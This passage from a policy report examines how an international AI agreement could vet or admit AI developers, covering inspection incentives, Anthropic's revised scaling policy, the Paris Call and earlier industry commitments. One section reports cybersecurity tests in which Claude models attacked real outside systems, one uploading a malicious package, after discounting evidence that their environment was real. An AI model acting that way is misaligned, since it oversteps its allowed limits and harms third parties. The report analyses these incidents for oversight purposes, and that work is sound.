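Like the entry terms for governments, inspection works as a screen only if it costs a dishonest developer much more than an honest one. Suppose a developer can earn $3 billion in members' markets only if it accepts inspectors. Inspection costs any developer $200 million in staff time and delays, so a developer that intends to comply gains $2.8 billion by accepting.

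Another developer plans a secret training run that would break the rules and bring it $5 billion. If it refuses inspection, it loses the markets but keeps the $5 billion. If it accepts, inspectors have a 60% chance of finding the run, in which case it loses both the markets and the value of the run. That leaves a 40% chance of keeping the combined $8 billion, which, less the $200 million cost of inspection, is worth $3 billion on average, so the developer refuses. Inspection would reduce the combined value from $8 billion to $3 billion, costing this developer $5 billion, compared with $200 million for the honest one.

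The result depends on how likely the inspectors are to find the run. If they had only a 20% chance, the dishonest developer could expect $6.2 billion and would accept, so its consent would reveal nothing. With these numbers, the chance has to be above 35% for consent to be informative. The result also depends on the value of the run. If the run would bring only $2 billion, the developer would do best to accept inspection and drop its plan. Its consent would then show that it would comply while the inspectors were there, whatever it had originally wanted.

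An honest developer might also refuse inspection. If it saw a 10% chance that inspectors would leak secrets worth $30 billion, the expected loss would be $3 billion, and accepting would leave it slightly worse off than refusing. Members would then mistake a cautious company for a dishonest one. They could reduce the risk of leaks by letting inspectors examine sensitive records only on the developer's premises and barring them from working for its rivals afterwards.

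### How quickly commitments change

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed it to stop developing and releasing models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Assessors who vetted the company in 2025 would have recorded this commitment to pause, but on 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with more flexible plans. It announced the new policy on the day it took effect, so members of an agreement would have had no warning.

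Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that said the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The policy adds that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

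*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded such commitments from any AI company were worthless. These critics have a point, because a promise to pause requires little of a company until it has to pause, and Anthropic withdrew this one before then. An assessor should therefore have given the promise much less weight than a sacrifice the company had already made.

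Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises a delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. Both promises depend on good information about competitors, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic (2026)).

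These conditions make the change less damaging for an international agreement than it first appears. Anthropic mainly objected to restraining itself while its rivals carried on. An agreement that bound those rivals and let inspectors verify their compliance would remove that objection and could supply the missing information. The February decision is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic would not keep a burdensome limit alone, but much weaker evidence that it would break one that applied to everyone. Anthropic kept its limits on military use in the same week that it gave up this commitment, so assessors should judge each promise separately.

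By autumn the company's public position had moved again. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities and committed Anthropic to accept embedded outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, though limits on the speed of development would still require coordination across the industry and between governments. In November Amodei proposed a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejected a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the plan a step in the right direction but wanted AI research paused as soon as possible, partly to show China that the effort was serious. By that reasoning, the pause itself would be a costly signal.

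Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in total, and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, November 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). If news of a pause cut that value by a tenth, shareholders would lose about $175 billion. They could not easily replace the founders, but a falling share price would make it harder for the company to raise money and to keep employees it pays partly in shares.

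Anthropic's answer is its legal structure as a public benefit corporation, which requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's IPO filing understates both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and interprets its core business plan as using AI to build better AI. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone besides investors, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

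A listing does help assessors in one respect, because a company can face lawsuits and penalties for misleading investors. Assessors can compare what it tells investors with what it tells governments. In Anthropic's case, they would want to ask how a plan to automate AI research fits with its chief executive's call to limit it. The two may be compatible if the company expects to race until a law restrains everyone, but assessors would find that useful to know.

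A single check at entry would soon be out of date. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026. Members could require developers to give several months' notice before weakening a safety commitment. They could also repeat the vetting after a stock market listing, merger or change of chief executive. A developer that refused to give notice would lose its approval, so the other members would at least have warning before its conduct changed.

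### When the models do not do what the company wants

A developer that intends to comply can also fail, because it does not fully control its own models. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

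Nobody at the company had chosen to attack those systems, so even a perfect test of its leaders' intentions would not have predicted the incidents. Inspectors would have had a better chance of preventing them by checking whether the test computers could reach the internet. Direct vetting therefore needs a technical examination of how a developer contains and monitors its models, which the developer should have to pass even if its leaders seem trustworthy.

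## Letting developers sign or join

Direct vetting lets inspectors examine a developer, but the developer makes no commitments of its own and has no say in the rules. Direct admission makes it a member of the agreement. If joining is burdensome enough, a developer's decision to join may also reveal something about its intentions that its host state's signature cannot.

### Degrees of participation

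Companies can take part in talks with governments without promising anything. At two meetings, governments heard what AI companies wanted but gained no commitments from them. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were due at a working lunch during the G7 summit in June. In September, the leaders of three of the largest AI companies briefed the UN Security Council. *« Pour le bien de l'humanité »*, a report on the French site Developpez.com, said Amodei told the council that badly managed AI could endanger humanity.

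Treaties are generally open only to states and intergovernmental organisations. A developer that wants to commit itself can instead sign a political declaration, which no court would enforce, or a contract like those that seabed miners sign with the International Seabed Authority. It can also join an organisation that admits private members. Some only let these members advise or help draft technical standards, while others let them vote on the rules.

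### Three institutions with private participants

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, coordinates radio frequencies and technical standards. It has 194 member states, and hundreds of companies also belong as "sector members" or in similar categories. These companies pay annual fees, join the groups that draft standards, and help approve many of the standards. Governments keep the final say over standards that affect regulation or policy, and only governments vote at the conferences that revise the ITU's treaties. A company normally needs its own government's approval to join, unless that government has told the ITU that its companies may apply directly.

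This arrangement would suit the technical parts of an AI agreement, such as a common format for test results, because developers know the most about them. But it would be a poor screen, because telecommunications companies join the ITU to influence standards, and a developer with bad intentions would want to do that too.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) gives private groups a vote. Each of its 187 member states can send two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual conference. The government nominates all four, but it must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's main employers' and workers' organisations. Each delegate votes individually and can oppose the government.

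A new labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If every delegate voted, that would be 499 of 748 votes. Governments hold 374, too few to adopt a convention alone. Employers hold 187 and would need at least 63 other delegates to join them to block one. Employers help write a convention, but it binds only the states that ratify it, and those states answer for any breach.

Independent votes could help members of an AI agreement spot involuntary defection early. If a government voted for a training limit and its developers' delegate voted against it, the other members would know that the government might struggle to make its developers comply. An ILO employer delegate is an imperfect model, though, because that delegate speaks for thousands of businesses, few of which could undermine a convention alone. A delegate for American frontier developers would speak for about five companies,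 any of which could break a training limit.

The third institution, the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), certifies private security companies as well as admitting them as members. In 2007 guards from Blackwater, an American security company, killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. Governments, security companies and human rights groups then negotiated an International Code of Conduct, which 58 companies signed in November 2010. By 2013 more than 700 had signed. That September the code's supporters founded ICoCA to oversee it, but only 135 companies, fewer than one in five signatories, joined at the start. Membership brought fees, monitoring and, later, certification, while signing the code had required little of companies.

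Governments, companies and civil society groups each hold four seats on ICoCA's board. Decisions need support from all three groups, so companies can block a rule but cannot pass one alone. To become certified, a company must have an independent auditor check it against a recognised standard and must give ICoCA further information about human rights. Some governments have made membership valuable to companies. The US State Department, for example, made membership a condition of bidding for its main contracts to guard diplomats.

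Much less is known about whether members behave better. ICoCA collects annual self-assessments, visits companies in the field and can suspend or expel members that do not meet its requirements. But as with money laundering, a company's procedures are easier to check than its results. Members often work in places where victims have little chance of making a complaint, and nobody has reliable figures comparing their abuses with those of other companies. The legal scholars Sorcha MacLeod and Rebecca DeWinter-Schmitt have questioned how well certification ensures respect for human rights.

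### What the Paris Call asks of developers

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the same declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, at a meeting hosted by President Macron. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support evaluation by qualified independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. These qualifications let a developer decide that an evaluation would be inappropriate, or that what it already does is enough.

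The promise on shutting models down is more specific. Developers must have mechanisms to restrict, pause or stop the models they control, including during training and internal use, which are the two activities governments find hardest to observe. But a developer could keep this promise by building these mechanisms and never using them, because the declaration does not specify when a developer must stop.

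Other passages are even weaker. Developers "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove safeguards from models with published weights, but do not promise to prevent it. They "recognize" that internal governance must include continuous monitoring and reporting lines that protect their researchers, and say they are working on clear structures with independent oversight. Companies and governments together promise to share information about serious incidents and to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

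All signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. That promise currently adds little for a company based in the United States, because the federal review is voluntary and the government had not published its framework by October.

Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026) points out that the declaration sets no timetable or penalties, and asks who could force a developer to delay a launch if an independent test revealed a danger. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the declaration also contains no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked means of enforcement.

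Even the wording varied slightly between governments. The French presidency's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version both include verification among the areas that urgently need results. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word from the same sentence. An agreement that members meant to enforce would need a single authoritative text.

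### Who signed it

The published lists of signatories also differ.

| List | States | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November, Prime Minister of Canada | Six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway | Ten: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia |
| 10 November, Government.nl | Nine: the same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | Nine: the same companies without Sakana AI |
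| 10 November, Technomedia, describing the Élysée's list | Twelve, including Kenya but not Japan or the United Kingdom | Ten |

The Canadian page says that the declaration was open to new endorsements and the list was being updated, which could explain why the number of states grew. That does not explain why Britain and Japan appear on the Dutch list but not on the French one that Technomedia saw on the same day. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) confirms only that the British prime minister joined the call, so it remains unclear from these sources whether Britain signed the declaration.

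The most important absences are clearer. According to Stanciuc, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Technomedia also lists xAI among the companies that stayed away.

Of the five American developers that used the most computing power at the end of 2025, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed. By Epoch AI's estimates, these two accounted for about 48% of the computing power the five used. Most of the other signatories are much smaller developers, so the declaration is less complete than the number of signatories suggests.

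### What a signature reveals when the host state stays out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed although their host state, the United States, did not. Google and Meta, which have the same host state, did not sign, so the US government apparently let each company decide.

But these choices are weak evidence of what the three companies would do under a burdensome agreement. Anthropic had already let outside evaluators in, and the declaration calls for support consistent with existing arrangements. Anthropic also sold shares to the public ten days after signing, when a reputation for responsibility could have helped it with some investors and customers. A company that planned to ignore the declaration would have had much the same reasons to sign, though this doesn't mean that Anthropic signed in bad faith.

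The American government's absence is also ambiguous. The government might oppose international rules, dislike this particular text, or prefer the voluntary accord that Trump had signed with AI companies in September. Its absence doesn't show that it lacks control over its developers. Other members could conclude only that it had not promised to make the three companies keep their commitments, and that if a company broke them, no host government would have broken a promise of its own.

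### The Seoul commitments and the EU code

Two earlier sets of promises have longer records. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to explain the thresholds at which the company would consider risks intolerable and how it would keep its models below them. In extreme cases, each company promised not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the model below those thresholds.

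The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. DeepSeek did not sign. The list was broader than the Paris Call's, and the promise to give up a dangerous model was stronger than anything in the Paris Call. But each company set its own thresholds, so a company that disliked the promise could set them where they would rarely apply.

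By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them among the twenty Seoul signatories. The other eight signatories had apparently not kept the promise that was easiest to check. Publishing a framework did not guarantee that a company would follow it. British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic has since replaced its pledge to pause with more flexible plans.

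The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is backed by a law, the AI Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of the most advanced models. More than two dozen companies had signed by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

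Developers must obey the AI Act whether or not they sign the code, so Meta is still bound by the Act after refusing. Following the code is one way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to show it by other means and can expect more questions from the Commission. The burden of signing is therefore only what the code requires beyond what the company would have had to do anyway.

Evidence of compliance with the code is hard to find, partly because developers send their detailed safety reports to the Commission's AI Office and need not publish them in full. The AI Office also said that, in the first year, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. The Commission reportedly plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI even though both signed the code, and those investigations may reveal more about compliance.

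| Developer | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code, August 2025 | Paris Call, 9–10 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| xAI | Signed | Signed one chapter | Did not sign |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |

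### Whether signing was costly enough

None of the three required enough sacrifice to separate developers that meant to comply from those that did not. The Seoul commitments came closest in principle, because giving up a valuable model would be a large sacrifice. But a company would have to give up the model only later, and only if it judged that its own threshold had been crossed. A developer that expected to revise its threshold first could sign as easily as one that meant to comply.

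Other members learn little from a signature of this kind. If, for example, half of all developers mean to comply, and 90% of those and 70% of the others sign, then signing raises the chance that a developer means to comply from 50% to only about 56%. Refusal is more informative, since it lowers that chance to 25%, but this holds only if companies refuse because of the commitments themselves. Google signed at Seoul and in Brussels but not in Paris, so its absence in November may have had more to do with that declaration or its timing than with a general dislike of commitments.

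Members could make a signature more informative by attaching duties that start at once. For example, they could require each signatory to let an evaluator it had not chosen examine its most capable unreleased model within 60 days, or to deposit $1 billion that it would lose if an independent panel found a serious breach. Suppose that an honest developer has a 5% chance of losing the deposit and a dishonest one has a 60% chance. Their expected losses are then $50 million and $600 million, so if signing is worth $200 million to each, only the honest one signs. As with inspection, this works only if the panel is likely to catch a dishonest developer.

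Fewer developers would probably sign under such terms, just as far fewer security companies joined ICoCA than had signed its code. But members would learn more from the shorter list.

### Influence over the rules

The most common objection to company membership is that developers would use it to weaken the rules. The ILO had a version of this problem in 2012, when its employers' group disputed whether an ILO convention protected the right to strike and refused to agree on which countries' cases the conference committee should examine. Employers did not need a majority to stop the committee's work, because the committee relied on agreement between employers and workers. It examined no individual cases that year, for the first time in its history. The dispute continued for over a decade and eventually reached the International Court of Justice.

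The danger would be greater in an AI agreement because it would have fewer members. Suppose a council has ten states and five developers, each with one vote, and decisions need a two-thirds majority. The ten states could pass a rule if they all agreed, but the five developers and one state could block it, and that state might well be their host. A government that wanted to avoid a limit could leave most of the opposition to its companies.

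Developers excluded from meetings would still have influence, since they already lobby their governments. The calls that reportedly preceded Trump's delay of his executive order in May were private. In a formal body, other members could at least see what the companies had argued for. A reasonable compromise would follow the ITU by letting developers propose and comment on technical standards, while leaving votes on limits, penalties and admissions to states. Developers should have no part in choosing their own inspectors, even if they can vote on other matters.

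Company membership also helps with writing the rules, because developers know which tests a model could pass without being safe and which records would reveal a secret training run. Inspectors who wrote the rules without developers might demand records that no developer keeps. The developers' advice would still serve their own interests, so the other members would need their own experts to judge it.

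### When the host government says no

A developer can keep its commitments only as long as its host government lets it. Chan reports that the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June raised worries in Europe and Canada about depending on American companies, and that Canada's prime minister said the order showed the need to "build out and diversify".

The same order would have stopped Anthropic from keeping a promise to let foreign inspectors test those models. The company's defection would have been involuntary, but the other members would still have lost their access.

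Members could ask a host government that will not join for a narrow written promise not to prevent its developers from reporting incidents or admitting inspectors, and to give notice before changing its mind. The ITU's requirement that a company's government approve its application has a similar effect. If the host government refused even this promise, members would have a warning before they relied on the company.

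The company might also resist its government, as Anthropic did over military use of its models. But members could not expect most companies to risk so much revenue for an international inspection.

### Agreements between competitors

Competition law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to limit what they produce. If several developers agreed among themselves to delay their next models, an American or European authority could treat the agreement as a cartel, even if its purpose was good. Customers could also sue. Sharing information about a dangerous flaw usually carries much less legal risk, if the companies do not exchange prices or product plans.

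Governments can reduce this risk by imposing the limit themselves, because developers that obey a legal cap on training runs have not made an agreement with one another. The US government can also sponsor voluntary agreements between companies under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. It did this during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.

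Courts sometimes also take a foreign government's orders into account. American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices, and won a jury verdict and a judgment of about $147 million in 2013. The companies argued that Chinese law had required them to coordinate. In 2021, a federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed out of respect for China's regulation of its exporters. The dismissal came eight years after the judgment, which is longer than an AI developer would want to wait to learn whether it could lawfully slow down.

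Direct admission is therefore safest when each developer makes its commitments separately to an international body and governments have approved any common limit. The need for government approval makes the host state important again. Without the United States, American developers could share incident reports under an agreement, but they would take a serious legal risk by agreeing to pause together.

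### The companies that stay away

The developers most likely to break the rules also have the most reason not to sign. Russia's Wagner Group, whose fighters were accused of killing civilians in several countries, never joined ICoCA. Any agreement to limit training worldwide would have to include most of the largest AI developers missing from the Paris Call. If only the signatories slowed down, the others would gain ground on them. That concern was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

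This objection is strongest against agreements that limit training. An incident-reporting scheme can still be useful if only half the developers join, because each report may help others avoid the same accident. A training limit that covered only half of them might just change which company reached a dangerous capability first.

Members can give developers a financial reason to join. The State Department did this with security companies by tying ICoCA membership to its contracts, and governments could do the same with contracts for AI. Large customers such as hospitals and banks might do so too. But a rule that made membership almost unavoidable would amount to regulation again, and joining would no longer be much evidence of a developer's intentions. Members might accept that tradeoff if they had good inspectors, because they would depend less on knowing each developer's intentions.

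### Companies inside an allied project

Companies could also join through a public-private partnership. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes one in which the United States, its allies and AI companies would carry out frontier training runs together. The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them.

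The companies would contribute money, equipment and expertise, and could profit from the resulting models. In return they would get clear terms of access before they joined, but not a vote. Belfield considers consensus, equal votes and votes weighted by contribution, but thinks each could lead to deadlock or leave the US government outvoted. More probably, the government would notify and consult the companies and allies, then decide. They could object, and could withdraw if they disagreed strongly enough.

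Belfield prefers this to nationalisation because paying a market price could cost the government trillions of dollars, and paying less would provoke fierce legal and political opposition. Companies would also cooperate more willingly if they expected to profit. In a comparison of private, national and allied projects, Belfield ranks the allied project first on five of seven desirable properties, including safety and legitimacy. It ranks second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility.

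The partnership would make some breaches harder to hide. Allies and companies would need to know when a training run would start and how much computing power it would use, and the project could share part of that information with rivals. A leader planning a surprise attack with advanced AI would also have to hide the plan from many partners or persuade them to go along.

Joining early could be a credible signal that a developer does not plan to run secret projects. Moving its training into a shared facility would remove much of its ability to run them, which would matter more to a company that wanted to. But a later phase of Belfield's plan would fold the remaining frontier projects into the partnership. Companies could then hardly refuse to join, and leaving would mean giving up frontier training, so the right to withdraw would give them little protection against a US government that wanted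 to move faster than they thought safe.
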